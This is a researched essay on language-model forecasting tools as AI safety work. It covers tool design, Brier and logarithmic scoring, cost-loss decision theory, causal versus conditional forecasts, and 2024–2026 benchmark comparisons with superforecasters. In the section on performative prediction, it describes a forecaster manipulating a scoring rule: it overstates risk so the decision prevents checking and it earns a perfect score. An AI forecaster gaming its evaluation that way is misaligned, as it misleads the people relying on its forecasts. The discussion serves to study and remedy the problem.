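# Machine learning forecasting tools and decision quality on AI risk

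## What forecasting tools are and why they were proposed as AI safety work

A machine learning forecasting tool is a computer system that gives probabilities for future events, such as elections, wars, interest rate changes and product launches. Today it is usually a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plus software that searches the news, runs the model several times and combines the results. Since 2021 a group of AI safety researchers has argued that building such tools is safety work because governments and companies with better forecasts would handle powerful AI more wisely.

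Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to release a new model, or a regulator is deciding whether to allow it. Staff ask a forecasting tool how likely it is that, within a year of release, somebody uses the model in a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. The tool returns 3%. Most of them had assumed the risk was negligible. Now they have to decide whether to trust the number, whether 3% is a lot, and whether holding the model back would reduce the risk, given that a competitor may release something similar next month. A more accurate tool would give them more reason to trust the number, but it wouldn't help them answer the other two questions.

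The case is invented, but test questions much like it exist. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting tools. The question was whether people would widely attribute a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025.

### From a question to a probability

Forecasting starts with a question whose answer can later be marked right or wrong. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows the usual format with a question about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023. It resolves yes only if the rocket leaves the pad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on April 30. Harm from an AI model is much harder to define this precisely. The answer to the ForecastBench question depends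 on what people attribute to AI, so an attack that nobody traced to AI would count as a no.

Next, the system breaks the question into sub-questions. When Halawi and colleagues asked a model directly for search terms about an election, the searches focused on polls. When they had it write sub-questions first, the searches also covered campaign finance, the economy and geopolitics. Their system ran these searches on news archives, used a cheaper model to rate each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and summarised the articles that passed. The newer AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, lets the model run its own searches and choose each query based on the results of the last one.

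The model then writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Alur and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same question produce different forecasts, because a run can miss a key article or use the wrong base rate (how often similar things have happened before), and because language model output is partly random. Their tool therefore makes ten independent runs. Having another model combine the ten into a single forecast did worse than taking a plain average, because that model gave too much weight to outliers. It worked better to give the supervising model a narrower task, in which it lists the points on which the runs disagree, searches for facts that would settle them, and replaces the average only when its confidence in the change is high.

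Last comes recalibration. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, a habit that Alur and colleagues trace, tentatively, to training on human ratings. They correct for it by stretching the odds. If p is the raw probability and q the corrected one, then

log(q / (1 − q)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula changes a forecast of 60% to 67%, and one of 85% to 95%. It has a larger relative effect on small probabilities, reducing 3% to 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. The measured gains from this step came mostly from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, so they are weak evidence that a small probability of disaster should be reduced twelvefold. A safety team would benefit from asking for the unadjusted forecast too.

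Most current tools are variations on this design. *LEAP* (2026) lists the parts of recent systems as decomposition, retrieval, combining several forecasts, and calibration. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best systems now approach the performance of skilled human forecasters on tournament-style questions.

### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a tool gives 80% to a ceasefire, 30% to an interest rate cut and 10% to a minister's resignation. The ceasefire happens, the rate doesn't change, and the minister resigns. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and the average is 0.31. Answering 50% to every question would have scored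 better, at 0.25, and most of the tool's score came from its confident error about the resignation. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Averaging several runs helps because the score squares each error. If one run gives 0% and another 100%, their squared errors average 0.5 whatever happens, while the squared error of their midpoint, 50%, is 0.25. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* takes a general rule from older work on combining models, which is that the error of the average equals the average error of the members minus a term for how much they differ. Averaging ten runs that make the same mistake therefore doesn't reduce the error.

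On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.118 (lower is better) and the average of ten runs scored 0.114. Recalibrating that average improved it to 0.108. Without search, the ten-run score was 0.123. These differences are small, but the differences between people are not huge either. On the same questions, superforecasters scored 0.111 and members of the public scored 0.145.

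A superforecaster is a person whose record in forecasting tournaments is among the most accurate. Such people are rare. According to the literature that Alur and colleagues summarise, subject-matter experts often forecast poorly in their own field, and skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. A good record on elections and interest rates is therefore only indirect evidence that a person, or presumably a machine, can forecast AI risk well.

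Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster may still know very little. If a fifth of the questions in a set resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 20% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16 without distinguishing between any of the questions. Calibration is also hard to check for low probabilities, like the one in the release case. Of a few dozen events forecast at 3%, one or none might happen, and either result would be consistent with a true rate well above or below 3%.

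### The proposal of 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda for machine learning researchers in four areas. Three concern the AI system itself: making it withstand attacks and unusual events (robustness), detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour (monitoring), and giving it the right goals (alignment). The fourth, which the paper first called external safety and is now known as systemic safety, concerns the surroundings in which people run the system. It includes forecasting and the use of machine learning for cyberdefence.

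Forecasting tools were proposed as AI safety work because a reliable AI system will not keep anyone safe if the institutions steering it decide badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with nuclear weapons, which were dependable throughout the Cold War but still brought the world close to catastrophe several times through misunderstanding and political turbulence. They expect the decisive choices about AI to come in similar crises. The comparison shows that bad decisions can make a dependable technology dangerous, but it is less clear that forecasts were what the leaders of the time lacked.

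Hendrycks and colleagues call for two kinds of tool, both meant for political leaders and military command centres. Forecasting tools would assign probabilities to geopolitical, epidemiological and industrial events over the coming months or years. Machines might do this better than people because they can process more information, work faster, be nonpartisan and draw on several perspectives. Researchers could test the tools on pivotal past events, using only data from before each event. Advisory systems would identify questions worth asking, retrieve similar situations and base rates, suggest options and point out trade-offs. They might also identify risks that nobody had thought of, whereas forecasting refines estimates of known risks. Hendrycks and colleagues call the approach speculative and warn that users might rely too heavily on an accurate tool or take more risks because of it.

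Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, describe the idea in terms of safety engineering. Accidents in complex systems rarely have one root cause, so engineers also look at background factors such as safety culture, competitive pressure and staffing. Hendrycks and Mazeika include "leadership epistemics" among these factors, meaning the awareness, prudence or wisdom of leaders and the collective intelligence of their organisations. Forecasting research is meant to improve leadership epistemics.

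The academic paper did not discuss existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that much of its intended audience would not have been receptive, and they reviewed the agenda again in terms of existential risk. This version of the argument is closer to the release case. They argued that better forecasts could help governments write better regulations, help set AI strategy, and prevent hasty deployments by developers who wrongly believe that others are further along. The last effect is plausible, but only when the rival really is behind, because an accurate forecast that the rival is ahead would presumably make the developer hurry.

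The post rates forecasting and decision support three out of three for neglectedness but two out of three for importance, on the grounds that they would not solve any fundamental problem in AI safety on their own. It calls the area tentative because work on prediction might also make AI systems more capable in general. It also cites a criticism by the writer Nassim Taleb that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare disasters.

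A good score on tournament questions is little evidence that a tool would forecast well in a fast-moving crisis. The forum post refers to moments like the Cuban Missile Crisis, when leaders decide within hours and on gut feeling, whereas the tournament questions that Halawi and colleagues collected stayed open for about 70 days on average. A tool can answer within minutes, but someone has to think of the question first.

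### Autocast, a dataset of tournament questions

Researchers needed datasets of questions with known or awaited answers to train or test forecasting tools. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), by Zou, Xiao and colleagues including Hendrycks and Steinhardt, introduced one called Autocast. It held 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments (Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell). Each question came with its dates, its answer if there was one yet, and a record of how the human crowd's forecast had changed over time.

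The more original part was a collection of over 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. It made it possible to backtest a forecasting tool, which means testing it on questions that have already been resolved. The tool is given only articles published before the outcome, as a human forecaster would have had at the time. People can't practise estimating how likely the Soviet collapse looked in 1980, because they already know it happened, but a model trained only on text from before then would not contain the answer. The test is invalid if later text gets into the training data or the articles.

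The models of 2022 did much worse than the human crowd. On yes-or-no questions, the best model got 65% right, compared with 92% for the crowd and 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the best model got 37% right and the crowd got 81%. The crowd's figures slightly overstate human foresight because they come from its last forecast before each question closed, when much of the news was already out, but the models could use articles up to the same point. The models did worst on science and technology, the category that includes questions about AI, while the crowd did about equally well in every category.

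In an appendix, Zou and colleagues explain how the work is meant to reduce existential risk. They hope automated forecasts will one day settle factual questions for legislatures, regulators, industry associations and company managers. In their account, forecasts would lower AI risk mainly by helping leaders foresee and avoid conflicts, which would reduce the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. They barely mention decisions about releasing particular models.

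The same appendix contains some of the best objections to the project. Tournaments work for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, and the risks that matter most may lie below that range or be missing from the list of questions. Scores also penalize forecasters little for ignoring rare disasters. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who states 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and one who states zero has 0.0100, a difference too small to matter on a leaderboard.

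Zou and colleagues also worry about how users will respond to forecasts. People may read 3% as "it won't happen", or a tool may increase their confidence more than their knowledge, leading them to act more boldly than they would have without it. Others may put off a decision until the forecast becomes more certain. Such a delay can do more harm when a regulator is deciding about a model already on the market than when a company is deciding whether to release one.

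### What has to go right

For the 3% estimate to make anyone safer, five conditions must hold. First, it must be an accurate answer to the question that matters, which is how much harm would follow if the company released the model compared with if it waited. A good estimate of billion-dollar cyberattacks in general does not answer that question. Second, the estimate must reach the people who decide in time. Third, they must believe it. Fourth, it must change their choice, which happens only if it moves them across a decision threshold, the probability above which they would choose differently. If the company would hold back only at 10%, moving from 0.1% to 3% makes no difference. Fifth, the new choice must lower the risk, and a delay that sends customers to a less careful rival may not. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about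 a third of the time.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would object to this picture. They argue that work on background factors deserves credit even without a direct line to a prevented failure, because accidents in complex systems involve feedback loops and indirect causes. They have a point about any single forecast, since a tool that thousands of officials consult could do good in ways that nobody could trace. But the good would still have to come through decisions that somebody made better because of a forecast. Having many such paths makes it more likely that some of them work, though some could also do harm.

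Different links require different evidence. Benchmarks and tournaments measure accuracy, mostly on short-term questions about world events, and the track record of forecasts about AI shows how much of that accuracy carries over to AI. Institutional history is the evidence on whether forecasts reach decision-makers, since governments and companies had forecasters long before they had language models. How forecasts affect people's beliefs is easier to study in controlled experiments, in which only some participants see a forecast.

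Decision theory gives the conditions under which a new probability should change a choice, and experiments and case reports show whether it did. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 forecasting competition for the gap between predictive skill and profitable decisions, even though finance should be an easy case because good forecasts there turn into money quickly.

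The link from a changed choice to lower risk is the hardest to observe, because nobody can see what would have happened if the company had gone ahead. Evidence for this link has to come largely from theoretical models of competing developers and from observing whether cautious or reckless actors adopt the tools. Cautious actors give great weight to the harm their AI could do to others, while reckless ones give it little weight or misjudge how likely it is.

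## Theory: when a better forecast leads to a better choice

The staff in the release case had to decide whether a 3% chance of harm was high enough to justify waiting. In decision theory, that depends on how the cost of waiting compares with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that delaying a model costs the company $10 million and averts a harm that would cost $200 million. If the probability of harm is p, releasing the model has an expected cost of $200 million × p, which is more than $10 million when p is above 5%. The decision threshold is therefore 5%, and a company that trusts the 3% forecast should release. If the harm would cost $2 billion, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the same forecast would be a strong reason to wait.

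Meteorologists have used this rule for decades. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, state that any user of weather forecasts should take precautions when the probability of the event exceeds C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. The loss needn't be money, but somebody has to put a number on it. A company that ignores harm to others will have a smaller L, and so a higher threshold, than one that counts it.

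### The value of a forecast

Suppose 8% of releases like this one would lead to the harm. A company that knows only this base rate expects to lose 16 by releasing and 10 by delaying, so it always delays. The value of information is how much a forecast lowers the expected loss from the best available choice.

Tool A sorts models into two equal groups, one with a 2% chance of harm and one with 14%. Both numbers are accurate, and they average 8%. The company releases the models in the first group, at an expected cost of 0.02 × 200 = 4, and delays those in the second, at a cost of 10. Its average cost falls from 10 to 7, so the tool is worth 3 per decision. With a perfect forecast, the company would delay only the 8% of models that would do harm, at an average cost of 0.8. Tool A therefore provides about a third of the benefit of a perfect forecast.

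Tool B puts 95% of cases at 6% and the other 5% at 46%. These numbers are also accurate and average 8%. But both forecasts are above 5%, so the company delays every model, as it did without a tool. Its cost stays at 10, so Tool B is worth nothing to it.

The Brier scores (lower is better) point the other way. When an event has probability p and the forecaster states p, the expected score is p × (1 − p). The two averages are:

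- Tool A: 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.070
- Tool B: 0.95 × 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.066

Stating 8% every time would score 0.0736, so Tool B improves on the base rate about twice as much as Tool A does. A tool can be more accurate on average without being more useful, because any movement towards the truth improves the score, but the company gains only when a forecast moves it across its threshold. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called average accuracy "quality" and usefulness "value".

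A better choice for the company can also raise the risk of harm. Without a tool, the company never releases a model and so does no harm. With Tool A, it releases half of its models, and 2% of those do harm. The company is better off by its own measure, but the overall chance of harm rises from zero to 1%. In this setting, a forecast can lower the risk only if it leads a company to hold back a model it would otherwise have released.

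Tool B is more useful than Tool A to some companies. A company for which delay costs 40, for example, has a threshold of 20% and would save 2.6 per decision with Tool B and nothing with Tool A. Palmer and Richardson cite a 1966 result of Murphy's that the Brier score, measured against the base rate, reflects the value of the forecasts averaged over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. Tool A is more useful for thresholds between 2% and about 10%, and Tool B is more useful over a much wider range, from about 10% to 46%.

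Other scores weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, puts most weight on thresholds near 0 and 100%, as Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) note in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*. Tools A and B have nearly the same logarithmic score, 0.252 and 0.250 (lower is better). Loveday and colleagues recommend plotting performance at every threshold for thunderstorm forecasts in Australia. A forecasting benchmark could publish the same plot, and a regulator could then look up how each tool performs at the regulator's threshold.

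Sometimes one forecaster is better than another for every decision problem. *Price Information Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on electricity storage, refers to Blackwell's ordering, the theory of when one source of information has this advantage over another. Roughly, it does when somebody could produce the worse forecasts by adding noise to the better ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that for calibrated forecasts the usual scores agree with such an ordering. When neither forecaster is better for every problem, as with Tools A and B, the scores could rank them either way.

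Weather forecasting offers real examples of both situations. Palmer and Richardson compared how well two forecasts from the European weather centre predicted more than 5 mm of rain in a day in summer 2014. The ensemble, which runs many simulations and gives probabilities, was worth more than the single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio. The single forecast was useful to people with middling ratios, but those with low or high ratios would have done better using the base rate. *GenCast* (2023), on a machine learning weather forecaster, also reports economic value for a range of users, because the Brier score doesn't account for how users decide.

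A forecast is also worthless to someone who can't act on it. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) gives the example of hail. Warnings generally come less than an hour ahead, too late for a farmer to protect the crops. The farmer can buy insurance, but that decision depends on how often hail falls in the area, so a better forecast of today's storm doesn't affect it. A regulator with no power over a foreign developer may be in much the same position.

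Researchers have applied the value of information to AI risk, but they measured changes in beliefs rather than in choices. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then rated how much each answer would change their estimate, allowing for how likely that answer was. Among questions resolving by 2030, popular ones from forecasting platforms were about a ninth as informative as those from the interviews. This is a good reason to choose questions more carefully, but an answer that changes beliefs may not change a choice. Tool B, for example, moves the estimate from 8% to either 6% or 46% without changing any choice.

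### Rare catastrophes

The Brier score averages over a range of probabilities, and the thresholds that matter for catastrophes take up a tiny part of that range. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 1% and a tool states 0.1%. The expected penalty for this error is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, the same as for stating 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025 at 0.02, about 250 times as large.

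The effect on a decision can be large. If delay costs 10 and the catastrophe would cost 2,000, the threshold is 0.5%. At the true probability of 1%, releasing has an expected cost of 20, twice the cost of delay, so the company should wait. A company that believes the 0.1% figure expects to lose only 2, so it releases. The error doubles its expected cost and exposes everyone else to a 1% chance of catastrophe. Recalibration can cause errors of this size. The AIA Forecaster's formula turns 3% into 0.24%, which would move a forecast from above this threshold to below it.

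Scores also take a long time to expose the error. Whenever the catastrophe doesn't happen, the tool that forecast 0.1% scores slightly better than one that correctly forecast 1%. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the worse tool scores better.

*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives a starker example. An event has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster states zero while another states 25%. The Brier score favours zero. In the original case, with its threshold of 5%, the forecast of 25% would lead the company to delay, at a cost of 10, and the forecast of zero would lead it to release, at an expected cost of 20. Jewson wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with a measure equivalent to the logarithmic score. This would help, because the logarithmic penalty for stating 0.1% when the probability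 is 1% is about 87 times the penalty for stating 50.9% when it is 50%. But catastrophes would still be rare, and the lower forecast still scores better on the logarithmic measure whenever nothing happens.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether forecasting skill is useful for extreme risks. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argue that tournaments are the wrong tool for them. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend tournaments but concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. The organisers of the US intelligence tournaments that made superforecasters famous chose questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes.

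They also use rough numbers to illustrate that forecasting skill helps little when someone must catch nearly every real danger. To catch half of the real dangers, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases and an ordinary forecaster in 31%. To catch 99% of them, the superforecaster would raise a false alarm in 90% of harmless cases and the ordinary forecaster in 96%.

The best argument from defenders of forecasting is that precaution needs probabilities too. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some warnings are frivolous, and someone has to separate these from the serious ones, or anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology. That sorting requires a judgment of probability, whether or not anyone states it. I don't think an appeal to precaution alone answers this argument well.

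The task is also easier than it looks, because a company with a threshold of 0.5% only needs to know whether the risk is above or below that threshold, and doesn't need to tell 1% from 2%.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, but overestimate them once asked to think about the possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Morris works, planned to test whether comparisons with familiar risks, such as being struck by lightning, give more consistent answers.

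### Conditional and causal forecasts

To know what difference its decision would make, a company or regulator needs a causal forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if the decision-maker deliberately takes some action. A conditional forecast gives the probability of the outcome given that somebody observes the action. The outcome can be more likely with the action than without it in one forecast and less likely in the other.

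Suppose a government is considering a licensing rule for AI models. Models turn out to be dangerous half the time. Governments respond to danger, so this one adopts the rule in 90% of cases where models are dangerous and 10% of cases where they are mild. The chance of a serious incident is as follows.

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 20% | 30% |
| Mild models | 2% | 4% |

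The rule lowers the risk in both rows. But adoption is also a sign that models are dangerous, so a good conditional forecast is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2% with the rule and 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.6% without it. An official who mistook these numbers for the rule's effects would conclude that it nearly triples the risk. Adopting the rule doesn't change which kind of model the government faces, so the causal forecasts weight both rows equally, which gives 11% with the rule and 17% without it.

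The models can mislead when there is a confounder, a common cause of the decision and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives an early example, in which a market appears to show that electing Hillary Clinton would raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. Whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both her chances of winning and the risk of an attack.

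A tournament can at best score the conditional forecast, not the causal one. If the question is whether an incident will happen given that the government adopts the rule, the organisers cancel the question if the government doesn't adopt it. Forecasters get the best expected score by answering 18.2% and 6.6%, so a tool trained on such questions would learn to give the numbers that mislead the official. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) suggests asking the tool for the causal answer, and one forecasting company, FutureSearch, has added this as a feature, but no outcome will show whether the answer was right.

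A decision can also reveal what the decision-maker knows. Suppose a company releases only models that pass its private safety tests. An outsider could correctly forecast a 1% chance of harm if the company releases its next model. The board would make a serious mistake if it used that forecast to justify releasing a model that had failed the tests. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses such a case to argue against basing decisions on conditional prediction markets. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed such markets, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias occurs when information arrives between the forecast and the decision. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing the timing of decisions in advance.

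The equivalent for a forecasting tool is to give it the test results before it makes its forecast, but a company may be reluctant to share them with an outside tool. *Decision Selection Bias* proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. For AI, this would mean randomly holding back one in twenty models that were ready for release. This is much safer than randomly releasing models that the company meant to hold back, but it improves only the forecasts of what happens without a release.

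Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a remedy in which the tool forecasts the outcome for many combinations of conditions and compares combinations that differ only in the decision. In the licensing example, it would fill in the four cells of the table, then average each column, weighting by how common the two kinds of model are, which gives 11% and 17%. Ten yes-or-no variables make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. That is too many to ask of a panel of people, but a tool could forecast them all at somewhat greater expense.

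The method works only if the list includes the important common causes and leaves out the decision's own effects. If licensing prevents incidents by making companies test more, comparing cases with equal amounts of testing would hide that benefit. Only one of the 1,024 combinations will occur, so nobody can check the rest. Alexander knows of at least one company that does something similar, but of no studies of how well it works. Tests of tools on conditional questions are also at an early stage.

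### Warnings that change the outcome

A useful forecast can look wrong because it changes what people do. In 100 cases, Tool A gives 50 forecasts of 14%, and the company delays all 50 models. About seven of them would have done harm, at a total cost of 1,400, while the delays cost 500. But the record shows 50 warnings and no harm. An auditor who didn't allow for the delays would conclude that the tool's forecasts are too high, and a rival tool that forecast 0% in all 50 cases would score perfectly. If the company switched to the rival, it would release the models, and about seven of them would do harm. Developers who trained a new tool on these 50 questions would teach it to make the same mistake.

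*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of Covid-19, where a forecast of rising cases leads governments to impose social distancing, and the cases don't rise. Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose the chance of harm is 14% if a company releases a model and zero if it delays, and the company delays whenever the forecast is above 5%. Any forecast above 5% is wrong because the company delays and the true probability becomes zero, while any forecast of 5% or below is wrong because the company releases the model and the true probability becomes 14%.

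The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the 1954 reply by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction equal to the outcome it causes. This is possible if people respond gradually. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast adds ten points to the chance that the company delays. A forecast of 5.8% is then correct, because the company delays 58% of the time and the remaining risk is 14% × 0.42, or about 5.8%.

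That forecast is accurate, but a false forecast of 10% would have made the delay certain and removed the risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes more generally that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions that shape their own outcomes, but that these are not always desirable. This doesn't mean tools should exaggerate, since users would presumably stop believing them.

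A better solution is to give a separate forecast for each choice: 14% if the company releases the model and zero if it delays. The company's response then doesn't make either forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice and no hidden common cause links the two. It could fail if, for instance, a published forecast alerted criminals to what the model can do.

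Separate forecasts are harder to score because, after a delay, nobody learns whether the 14% was right. A forecaster can exploit this. Suppose the true chance of harm after a release is 4%, so the company should go ahead. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of about 0.038 (0.04 × 0.96). A forecaster who instead states 6% for a release, and correctly states zero for a delay, causes the company to delay and gets a perfect score of 0. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules generally allow such manipulation. One of their remedies bases part of the forecaster's reward on how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker. Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem because hardly anyone acts on the forecasts they score, but it would arise if institutions began to act on the tools' forecasts.

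## Benchmarks and tournaments: how accurate automated forecasters are

On short-term questions about world events, the best forecasting tools are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Most of the evidence comes from two public tests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, which compare tools with people on events that haven't happened yet.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question, dataset and market, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Software writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. The market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket, which combine users' forecasts or bets into a running probability, or price.

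Tools had answered questions from 33 rounds by August 2026, but superforecasters had taken part only once, in July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 39 superforecasters made forecasts that month. The benchmark uses their median forecast.

The newer tools have therefore answered different questions from the human forecasters, and a better score might only mean easier questions. ForecastBench corrects for this by subtracting a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For market questions, the measure is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market price puts an event at 70%, a tool forecasts 80%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.09 and the tool's is 0.04, so the tool's adjusted score is −0.05, where a negative score means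 it beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their market questions and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017.

That figure comes from the 57 resolved market questions in their round. In the overall score, these count as much as the 521 dataset results, so the human baseline depends heavily on a small sample.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, early 2026) put the best tools 0.017 behind superforecasters, or about a year of progress. It projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July, four months before the projected date, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several tools from superforecasters. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41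 for the best tool, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a gap real. But a small real deficit could easily produce values around 0.15, so the test doesn't prove that the tools have caught up.

Cassi's tool also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named tool to do so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events, whereas looking up figures and calculating base rates helps on many dataset questions. Tools had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute says its results are more consistent with tools matching superforecasters than beating them, and that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time.

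Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the dispute, gives a longer list of objections in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the median of 39 people's forecasts already has much of the benefit of a crowd, though not of discussion. Good Judgment also seems right that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

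The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval has a more recent human baseline. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament for bots built by companies, hobbyists and Metaculus itself. It also asks ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, to answer some of the same questions.

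Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the January to April 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the choice. It then combined their forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

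The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, it is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots give 60% and the professionals 70%, the score is 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.7), or −15.4. A negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

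| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 is like giving a 41% chance to an event that the professionals gave 50% and that then happened. A score of −0.26 is like giving the same event 49.9%. The p-value for the summer gap is 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

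The choice of tool still matters a great deal. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far behind the ten best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The professionals could discuss each question, so these results address much of Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals led by a large margin, but that margin has almost disappeared in the two seasons Metaculus has reported since. But FutureEval doesn't test how well people revise a forecast over several months. Professionals also use language models, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out, so the human score includes some help from AI.

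In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete with anyone who enters. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 in summer 2025. Another company's bot came third in spring 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the cup for the first time in summer 2026. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users had put the chance of this at 15% in July.

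The win is weaker evidence than FutureEval because the 2025 cup had only 60 questions and most of the contestants were amateurs. Many people also answer only a few of the questions. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likens such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in the spring.

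### Copying the market

For its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a tool can do well without much forecasting by repeating that price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prices it was given. Bastani and colleagues explain that Cassi's tool also uses the price. When its forecast differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by almost 0.01, more than half the gap that then separated the best tools from superforecasters.

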